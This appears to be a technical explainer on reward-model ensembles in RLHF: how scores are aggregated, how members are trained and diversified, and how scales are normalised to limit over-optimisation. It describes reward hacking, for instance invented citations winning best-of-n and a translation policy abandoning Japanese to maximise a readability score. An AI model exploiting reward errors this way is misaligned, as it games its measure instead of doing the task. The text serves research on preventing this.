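# Reward-model ensembles: combining scores by mean, minimum and quantile to limit reward over-optimisation

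## How optimising against a learned reward goes wrong

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers train it on human or AI judgements about which responses are better. They use its scores in place of those judgements to train a language model or to choose among its responses. Training needs a score for every response the language model writes, and people cannot judge responses that quickly.

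A reward model's score is an imperfect measure of quality. If a model is optimised hard against it, the score keeps rising after the true quality of the responses has started to fall. Researchers call this stage over-optimisation or, more loosely, reward hacking. One remedy is to train several reward models, the members of a reward-model ensemble, and combine their scores for each response into one number using an aggregation rule, such as the mean, the minimum or a low quantile. Whether an ensemble helps depends on what errors reward models make and how optimisation produces responses that trigger them.

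### From preferences to scores

The training data are usually comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a judge marks the better one. To get from comparisons to scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

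Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that judges prefer A 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the model to make the recorded choices more probable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of the loss on each pair, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the judge's choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores much more than an expected one.

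The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary. The loss also constrains the scores only on responses that resemble the training pairs. The model still scores other responses, but no preference judgements support those scores.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning does change the model, which is called the policy in this setting. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) updates the policy over thousands of steps to make high-scoring responses more likely.

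Both methods shift the distribution of responses away from that of the starting model. Researchers usually measure this shift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response from the new policy, they divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting model and take the logarithm, then average over responses. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural.

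In reinforcement learning, developers often charge the policy for this movement. With such a KL penalty, the quantity that the policy maximises, in the per-response form of Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, is

score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

With β = 0.1, a response that the policy now writes ten times as often as the starting model did receives a penalty of 0.23. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one, a result restated in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). At β = 0.1, one extra point of score therefore multiplies a response's relative probability by e^10, or about 22,000, whether that point reflects real quality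 or an error in the reward model.

Researchers generally compute the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n. This gives 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, so the divergence grows slowly while the compute needed for sampling grows in proportion to n. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n samples. This is usually true for long free-form answers, so the error probably matters little for the experiments below.

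### The proxy-and-gold experiments

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of responses throughout optimisation, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked both that model's score, called the proxy reward, and the gold model's score, called the gold reward, which stands in for true quality. Most later work on ensembles uses this design.

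The gold reward rose, peaked and fell while the proxy reward went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold reward over the starting policy with two curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly the gains turn into losses. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so the whole gain is gone by four times the KL divergence of the peak. The team chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has infinite slope at the origin, and the team concedes that it probably fails there.

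One of their sample questions is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the selected answer is a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it is a rambling sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it is a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold score is also a model's estimate, so the pothole's higher score doesn't necessarily make it a better answer than the sponge.

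Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement-learning fits, one value of *a* worked for every size, and all of the improvement came from a smaller *b*, meaning a slower decline. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data had no effect. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

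Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence without raising the gold reward, and had the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this finding could be sensitive to their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, which makes divergence a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

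The 2022 paper never found a clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, they prove, for an idealised model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

While the KL budget K is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons in the dataset, further optimisation helps. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits improvement, and a larger budget only makes over-optimisation more likely. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the dataset size, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats.

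Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law that concerns data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n reached its highest gold reward. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55, and the peak gold reward followed it closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy). Plain log M fit nearly as well, at 0.990, and slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the exact form is less certain than the main result suggests. The experiments rule out growth roughly proportional to √M, which reached only 0.803. They did not use human preferences or train a policy. The law also concerns the height of the peak, and largely leaves the 2022 account of the subsequent fall unchanged.

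The fall also occurs well beyond the original setting. Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. With a wide KL budget, performance was often best after a quarter of the data. The pattern also appears when the reward comes from a language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria, which is now common. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weaker judge, then graded it on a separate benchmark with both that judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score rose to 72%.

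Better reward models delay over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues retrained their reward model on fresh responses from the current policy in each of four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, with most of the benefit in the first three, but some remained at the end. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that increasing the judge's size kept improving a creative-writing policy, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Accuracy on a fixed test set was a less reliable guide to policy quality than judge size. A judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Their results also complicate the usual advice to keep the policy close to the starting model, since the weakest regularisation they tried gave the highest gold ratings over the period they measured.

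### Why selection favours overestimated responses

Part of the problem would exist even if the reward model's errors averaged zero, because choosing the highest-scoring response favours responses with positive errors. Suppose three responses are each truly worth 0, and the reward model's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Best-of-3 picks a response with a score of +1 unless all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The average winning score is therefore 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75, although the true value is still 0.

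Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder for an item tends to be the one who overestimated its value most. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it affects any decision that picks the option with the highest estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that, because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality makes the expected maximum of several estimates at least as large as the maximum of their expectations.

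The more candidates there are, the more the winner's score tends to exceed its true value, though this excess grows slowly. If every option is truly worth 0 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average excess is about 0.85 for three options and about 2 for thirty, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For n options it stays below √(2 log n), a classical bound that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies to best-of-n. The KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n, which explains why rewards in these experiments tend to grow with the square root of the divergence.

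Real candidates differ in quality, which reduces how much the winner's score overestimates its quality. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the average overestimate as √(V(1 − λ)) × m(n), where V is the variance of the errors, λ is the share of the variance in scores that reflects true quality, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, λ is one half. With n = 16 candidates, m(n) is 1.77, and the winner scores on average 2.50 above the mean response, of which 1.25 is a real difference in quality and 1.25 is error.

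So noise of this kind cannot explain the experiments on its own. It makes the proxy reward overstate quality, but true quality still rises with n. Gao and colleagues derived the same result and concluded that something else must cause the decline. A constant error cannot cause it either, because, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes, adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. True quality declines only if the errors are largest on the responses that optimisation reaches.

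If one response in a hundred contains a confident invented citation, and the reward model scores it above every honest answer, best-of-n sampling selects such a response for about 4% of prompts at n = 4, 63% at n = 100 and 99% at n = 500. Choosing among honest answers improves quality slowly, so average quality first rises, then collapses as invented citations win more often. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this turning point the hacking threshold. They prove that under fairly general conditions the true-reward curve of best-of-n has at most one turning point. The curve may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how proxy and true reward are related.

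Reward models make such errors for at least two reasons. First, optimisation leads the policy to produce responses unlike the training pairs, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Second, the training data contain accidental regularities. If longer answers were usually better among the pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops improving the answers. Gao and colleagues expected failures outside the training distribution to explain most of the decline they saw.

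### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble relies on different reward models going wrong on different responses. If a second reward model in the example also badly overrates one response in a hundred, independently of the first, both overrate a given response only one time in 10,000. The chance that both badly overrate the same response at least once in 500 samples is about 5%, compared with a 99% chance of at least one such error with a single reward model. An aggregation rule that requires a high score from both members would avoid nearly all of these errors. Averaging has a weaker effect. The mean of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of one error, as in Arbuzov's formula for panels of judges, but averaging does not reduce any error that all the members share.

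The members' disagreement is also informative, because a single score mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that would remain even with more data, such as disagreement between people about which answer is better. If a reward model gives two responses equal scores, it might have learned from ample data that people split evenly, or its training data might have contained nothing like either response.

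Separately trained members can help to distinguish a lack of data from disagreement among people. Where data are scarce, the members' scores are poorly constrained and tend to differ, which signals epistemic uncertainty. With enough data, the members should agree even when people are divided. For example, if 60% of people prefer a short answer to a long one, every member should learn a score difference of about 0.41, the value at which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 60%.

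## Choosing and training the ensemble's members

The amount of disagreement between members is informative only if their training allows them to differ. Two reward models that start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons may give an unfamiliar response similar scores because they represent it with the same features. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the score is right. Members trained separately from pretraining onwards can differ more, but training them takes far more compute. Most work on building ensembles aims to avoid that extra compute without making the members too similar to be useful.

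### What can differ between members

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers often fine-tune it on example responses, then replace the layer that predicts the next token with a reward head, a small layer that turns the network's internal representation of the text into one number. Training on comparisons adjusts the head and, usually, the rest of the network. The ensemble's members can start to differ at any of these stages.

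Changing the random seed of the last training stage is the least compute-intensive way to make the members differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, the first study of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation in language models. They trained every member from the same language model, with five passes over the same comparisons. The seed changed only the starting weights of the reward head and the order of the training data.

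Members can also train on different data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used a form of bootstrapping. For each member, they counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability, so each member learned from about half of the distinct comparisons. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all the data, because training on less data makes each member worse. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes over the same data add nothing, which supports that choice.

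Ensemble members can also differ in their pretraining, which takes more compute. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained several models from scratch with different random seeds, which changed both the starting weights and the sample of web text used to train each model. They call a set of reward models built on these a pretrain ensemble. In a finetune ensemble, the members share one pretrained model and differ only in the seed used for reward training.

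Members can also come from different model families, such as Qwen and Llama, which differ in architecture, vocabulary and pretraining data. This looks like the most practical way to get diversity from pretraining, because a developer who uses published models doesn't have to pay for separate pretraining runs. The evidence for it is indirect, though. For their ensembles, Coste and colleagues used only Pythia models, Gleave and Irving used only small relatives of Gopher, and Eisenstein and colleagues used only T5 models, so none of these experiments measures how much changing the family would add to changing the pretraining seed. Families trained on much the same web text may still share many errors.

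### Evidence that diversity must start early

In the main experiment on this question, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a conversation helpfully, and summarising articles without factual errors. The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks, and from labelled examples of whether one text supports another for the third.

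The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, the usual test, but often disagreed when picking the best of many responses. The XL models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and 69.2% on helpfulness, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Given 64 candidate summaries, two XL models with different pretraining chose the same one 26% of the time, and two with shared pretraining did so 43% of the time. Two models choosing at random would agree 1.6% of the time.

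This problem is called underspecification. Many models fit the training data and do equally well on the held-out test, but disagree on inputs unlike the training data. Best-of-64 depends on the scores of extreme responses, which held-out comparisons of typical responses don't test.

Picking different summaries matters only if some are better than others, so the team also had other reward models score each winner. The table shows both results for Reddit summaries. The "gain" is how much higher the winner scores than an average candidate, according to the model that picked it. Dividing the team's published averages gives the share of that gain that also appears in the other models' scores.

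| Model size | Same top choice of 64, shared pretraining | Same top choice of 64, different pretraining | Gain confirmed, shared pretraining | Gain confirmed, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 30% | 94% | 80% |
| Large | 55% | 26% | 92% | 74% |
| XL | 43% | 26% | 89% | 76% |

At XL size, reward models pretrained separately from the one used for selection measured about three quarters of the gain that it measured. The rest was probably overestimation by the selecting model. Reward models that shared its pretraining measured 89% of the gain, so they missed more than half of that overestimate. At the two smaller sizes, they missed about 70% of the overestimate.

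Agreement between models with shared pretraining falls from 59% to 43% as the models grow, while agreement between separately pretrained models changes little. Fine-tuning seeds may therefore produce more diversity in larger models. The gap in confirmed gain remained at 3 billion parameters, but that is small by 2026 standards, and it is unclear how large the gap would be in today's models.

Ensemble members disagree more as the policy is optimised. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the team sampled five responses per prompt every 2,000 steps and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower for pairs with different pretraining. Members that rank responses similarly at the start can therefore diverge once a policy begins to exploit one of them. Pretrain ensembles also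 selected better responses than finetune ensembles on both tasks that used human comparisons.

### How well disagreement predicts error

Gleave and Irving had suspected the role of pretraining a year earlier, after a negative result. They wanted to use disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label, an approach called active learning. If members disagree about a comparison because they lack data, its label should be especially useful. Christiano and colleagues had found in 2017 that a similar method helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they tried.

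The members in the 2022 experiment were copies of a language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy had a new, randomly initialised final layer, and the whole network was then trained on human comparisons of summaries. At each step the algorithm drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and requested a label for one. One version chose the comparison on which the members' predicted probabilities varied most. Another picked a member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. After 4,096 labels, neither version had clearly beaten random selection.

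A simpler rule, choosing the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%, did no better. Gleave and Irving think this rule selected comparisons on which people disagree, where the uncertainty is aleatoric and another label adds little.

A poor selection rule could have caused the failure even if disagreement tracked error well, so they also tested directly whether it did. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. With the true probabilities known, they could measure an ensemble's error exactly, as the KL divergence between its predictions and those probabilities.

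Error was larger where members disagreed more, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. Disagreement therefore accounted for no more than 13% of the variation in error. Bootstrapping the data raised the correlation slightly, but the increase was within the margin of error.

The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. But disagreement among the members was a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members stayed too close to the model they all started from. Fine-tuning keeps most of what the pretrained model has learned, so it needs few labels but also leaves the members similar. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one.

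The T5 results fit this explanation, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not repeat the active-learning test with separately pretrained members. The 2022 study covered only summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat.

### How many members, and what they cost

Coste and colleagues compared ensembles of different sizes after flipping 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The final gold reward was noticeably higher with four members than with three, but ensembles of four and five performed almost equally in most cases. They expected diminishing returns from larger ensembles and used five members in most of their experiments.

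Measuring the spread of the members' scores accurately takes more members than this. Suppose the members' scores for a response are independent draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation calculated from three members' scores then has a standard error of 0.46. With five members this falls to 0.34, and with twenty to 0.16. A penalty based on the spread of five scores is therefore noisy for any single response, although some of the noise averages out over thousands of responses. But more members can't make up for a lack of diversity. Going from three members to 42 raised the correlation in the 2022 experiment by only 0.11.

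Each separate member needs its own memory and its own compute for training and scoring. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one 3-billion-parameter model take 6 gigabytes, and those of five take 30. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. One model took about an hour to train and 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 responses, while an ensemble of four took about four hours and 1,544 milliseconds. Running the members in parallel would remove most of the added delay but require more hardware. The policy's training time grows by a smaller factor than the scoring time, because the policy must also generate every response, one token at a time.

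A pretrain ensemble requires several pretraining runs, which usually cost far more than fine-tuning. Eisenstein and colleagues published their 15 pretrained T5 models, so others can reuse them at those sizes. Almost nobody can afford to pretrain five copies of a larger model just to build a better reward model, so researchers are interested in cheaper ways to build ensembles.

### Several heads on one backbone

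The cheapest construction that still gives separate scores shares everything except the last layer. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, used one language model, the backbone, to turn each prompt and response into a vector of features, z. Three linear heads with different random starting weights then each computed a score,

rᵢ = wᵢ · z

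and the lowest of the three became the reward. In OPT-1.3B, the model they used, z has 2,048 entries, so an extra head adds about 2,000 weights to 1.3 billion. Scoring a response takes one pass through the backbone, whatever the number of heads.

The experiment compared policies trained with PPO against a single reward model, an ensemble of three separate models, and one model with three heads. A gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the results. With the single reward model, the gold reward rose and then fell. The model with three heads reached a gold reward similar to that of the three separate models, averaged over three seeds.

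The model with three heads also needed much less training than the full ensemble, with one pass over the data compared with nine. Each separate model in the full ensemble needed three passes, and after only one pass the ensemble failed to prevent over-optimisation.

Ahmed and colleagues used only three members because they understood Coste and colleagues to have found no gain from a fourth or fifth. But Coste and colleagues report a noticeable gain from three to four. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that too many heads might add noise. Extra heads use almost no additional computing resources, so developers can easily test larger numbers.

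Averaging the scores of linear heads can't represent anything that a single linear head couldn't. The mean of three heads' scores is ((w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/3) · z, which is the score of one linear head with averaged weights. The differences between heads matter only under a rule such as the minimum or a penalty for spread.

Two heads' scores for a response differ by (w₁ − w₂) · z, where w₁ and w₂ are the heads' weights and z is the backbone's feature vector for the response. If the backbone is frozen, training brings the heads' weights closer together in every direction of feature space in which the training pairs differ, so their random differences remain only in directions that the pairs leave largely unconstrained. Disagreement between heads can therefore flag a response with unusual features, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the features themselves. If the backbone represents an invented citation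 in the same way as a real one, every head will score the two alike. Training the backbone together with the heads, as in the 2024 experiment, changes z but doesn't remove this problem.

### LoRA ensembles with a diversity term

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets members differ throughout the network while using little extra memory. It freezes each d × d weight matrix W of a pretrained model and learns a correction BA, where B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is much smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the correction contains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. Each member is a separate set of corrections, called an adapter, to the same frozen model, so eight members need little more memory than one. The corrections change the calculation from the early layers onwards, so each member needs its own pass, and scoring takes not much less computation than with separate models.

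Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and suspected that their members were too alike. The usual initialisation encourages this similarity because LoRA's B matrix starts at zero, so every member begins with the same features as the frozen model, and only a small update separates the members afterwards.

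To fix this, they make diversity part of the training objective. They stack the A matrices of all N members into one matrix with N × r rows. The rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is at most r if the members are identical, and N × r if all the rows are independent. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they use the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. They divide it by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so that larger weights do not count as greater diversity. Training increases this ratio while fitting the comparisons.

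For example, suppose two members each have an A matrix with a single row of length 1. If the rows are identical, the ratio is 1. If they are at right angles, both singular values are 1, so the nuclear norm is 2, the Frobenius norm is √2, and the ratio is about 1.41.

The team tested the method on Reddit summaries, with a 350-million-parameter reward model, and on helpfulness conversations, with Llama 2 7B. They report that the diversified ensemble estimated uncertainty effectively and that penalising this uncertainty reduced over-optimisation.

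The diversity term favours members with different weights, but these can still make the same errors. The loss on comparisons applies to the members' average score, so no single member has to be accurate on its own. All members also share one pretrained model, so the method is still a form of finetune ensemble.

LoRA may still be a better choice than linear heads when there is enough compute for the extra passes. Fu and Xue cite a 2024 comparison by Shun Zhang and colleagues in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than linear-head ensembles.

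### Merging the members into one model

Another way to save compute is to merge the trained members into one model, so that only that model has to score responses. WARM (weight-averaged reward models), a 2024 method, does this by averaging the corresponding weights of several fine-tuned reward models. If the members' weights are close together, the merged model's score is approximately the mean of the members' scores.

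Averaging the members' weights produces a single model, so scoring takes the same compute as with one reward model. But the merged model gives only one score per response, so developers cannot take a minimum or a quantile, subtract a penalty for disagreement, or watch for growing disagreement during training. The members must also start from the same pretrained model, because separately pretrained networks can store similar features in different places, and averaging their weights would usually destroy those features. Weight averaging therefore rules out separate pretraining, the source of diversity that helped most in the T5 experiments.

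Fu and Xue merge parts of a single network instead. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block, which processes one token at a time. Their method, UMM-RM, copies this block eight times to create a mixture of experts. A router chooses which copies, or experts, process each token. One expert is always active and contributes 75% of the block's output. The router selects two, four or six of the other seven, and these share the remaining 25%.

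After training on comparisons, the eight copies are averaged back into one block. The permanent expert keeps its weight of 0.75, and a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons sets the weights of the others. Training took about two hours, half as long as training an ensemble of four. The merged model scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model.

In PPO training with TinyLlama-1.1B, the versions with four and six selected experts generally reached higher gold rewards than WARM with three members and ensembles that combined four separate models' scores by the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the final policies' responses, the six-expert version beat the mean ensemble in 22.0% of cases and lost in 17.6%, with ties in the rest. The four-expert version beat the mean ensemble in 11.8% of cases and lost in 17.1%.

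These margins are small and the reward models were weak. The ordinary TinyLlama reward model got only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons right, worse than guessing. The gold model was larger but had trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. The method was also sensitive to the weight of the permanent expert. With that weight at 0.1, the proxy reward kept rising late in training while the gold reward fell. Even at the default setting, the gold reward declined somewhat after its peak. UMM-RM is a promising way to get a better single reward model with little compute, but, like WARM, it leaves no separate member scores.

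### Comparisons on current models

*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 small two-layer heads on a frozen backbone
- eight LoRA adapters, tested only up to 4 billion parameters because of their cost
- dropout, which runs the last layer of one model 20 times with different random sets of features switched off
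- a Bayesian linear head, which calculates the spread with a formula instead of training several members

The Bayesian head has an estimated probability distribution over its weights. It estimates the spread of a response's score as √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is the response's feature vector and H is a matrix that records how much the training pairs varied in each direction of feature space. The spread is large when a response has features that rarely varied between the training pairs. A very large number of linear heads drawn from the weight distribution would give the same spread.

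The study put an interval around each response's score, and the interval's width depended on the spread. It counted a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals did not overlap. Each method's ranking score rose with confident correct predictions and fell with confident wrong ones.

No method was best in every setting, and the size and origin of the starting model mattered most. The two methods with a frozen backbone did worse than LoRA and dropout when starting from the general-purpose Qwen3 models. They did much better with Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The Bayesian head ranked highest in most settings but fell behind the 20 heads after training on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Increasing model size helped less as the models got larger, which the study attributes to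 overconfidence.

*RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier work could have improved its results by starting from models already tuned for reward modelling. This advice is in tension with the evidence for introducing diversity early in training, because members that start from one trained reward model share its pretraining and any mistakes it learned from its 26 million training comparisons.

The study could not measure this drawback, because it scored the methods on RewardBench, a fixed set of comparisons, and did not use the methods to optimise a policy. The 25 T5 models had also looked nearly identical on a fixed test. Starting from a tuned model probably makes the members more accurate and their spread a better guide to ordinary errors. Its effect on the errors that policy optimisation exposes is unknown.

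Developers who want to use a minimum, a quantile or a penalty for spread need an ensemble that keeps its members' scores separate. If they have the resources for several full models, fine-tuning published models from different families is probably the best use of them, although this is extrapolated from results on pretraining seeds. If they have the resources for only one, several heads on that model are a reasonable start, but agreement between heads is weak evidence. The table compares the options for an ensemble of k members.

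| Option | Training cost | Cost of scoring a response | Diversity | Separate member scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately pretrained members | k pretraining runs and k fine-tuning runs | k passes, k models in memory | High: starts in pretraining | Yes |
| Published models from different families | k fine-tuning runs | k passes, k models in memory | Probably high, but untested in these experiments | Yes |
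| Separate fine-tunes of one model | k fine-tuning runs | k passes, k models in memory | Moderate: starts in reward training | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | k adapter runs | k passes, little more than one model in memory | Low without a diversity term | Yes |
| Several heads on one backbone | About one fine-tuning run | One pass, one model in memory | Low: last layer only | Yes |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | k fine-tuning runs | One pass, one model in memory | Moderate before merging | No |
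| Merged mixture of experts (UMM-RM) | About two fine-tuning runs | One pass, one model in memory | Limited: experts start as identical copies | No |

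## Putting the members' scores on one scale

An aggregation rule either compares the members' scores for a response or adds them up. Both require a score of 2 to mean the same thing from every member, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee.

### Why raw scores are not comparable

Only score differences within a prompt affect the training loss, so if r(x, y) is a member's score for response y to prompt x, the scores

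r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

fit the comparisons equally well for any function C of the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues pointed out that each member can end up with its own C(x), which makes the minimum and the median of raw scores meaningless. C(x) can also change from prompt to prompt, so subtracting one fixed number from all of a member's scores does not remove it.

Suppose two members each score the same two responses to a prompt. Member 1's scores average 1.2 and member 2's average 4.6. Centring subtracts each member's average from its own scores.

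| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1, raw | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Member 2, raw | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Minimum of raw scores | 1.0 | **1.4** |
| Member 1, centred | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Member 2, centred | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Minimum of centred scores | **−0.2** | −0.4 |

B has the higher raw minimum, but only because member 1 gives the lower score to both responses. Member 2's score for B would have to fall by more than 2.8 points to affect the result. After centring, A has the higher minimum. A has the higher mean both before centring (3.0 against 2.8) and after (0.1 against −0.1), because adding a constant to one member's scores shifts the mean of every response by the same amount.

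The constants also distort measures of disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits the expected disagreement between members into two parts, one from their prompt offsets and one from errors that vary between responses. In the example, the variance between the two members' raw scores is 4.00 for A and 1.96 for B, or 2.98 on average. The gap between the members' averages accounts for 2.89 of this, and only 0.09 remains after centring. So about 97% of the apparent disagreement comes from the arbitrary constants rather than the responses, and a penalty for raw spread would mostly depend on those constants.

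### How differences in spread distort the mean

Members that differ in training length, learning rate or starting model can end up with quite different spreads of scores, even though under the Bradley-Terry formula a difference of 1 always means a 73% preference. A member that ranks all its training pairs correctly can lower its loss further by doubling every score, which cuts the loss on a pair with a difference of 1 from 0.31 to 0.13. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this as a common failure, in which predicted probabilities drift towards 1 and the gaps between scores grow too large.

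This affects the mean as well. If member 1's centred scores were five times as large, at −1.0 for A and 1.0 for B, the mean would be −0.3 for A and 0.3 for B. B would now have the higher mean, although neither member's ranking had changed.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives how much influence each reward has on a sum. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the sum are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy can almost ignore the first. This happened when the team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other, whose scores varied more, measured readability. The policy learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. One output was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. These rewards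 measured different qualities, whereas the members of an ensemble estimate the same one, but the arithmetic of the sum is the same.

### Removing the offset during training

Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the loss on each training pair:

loss = −log P(judge's choice) + η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

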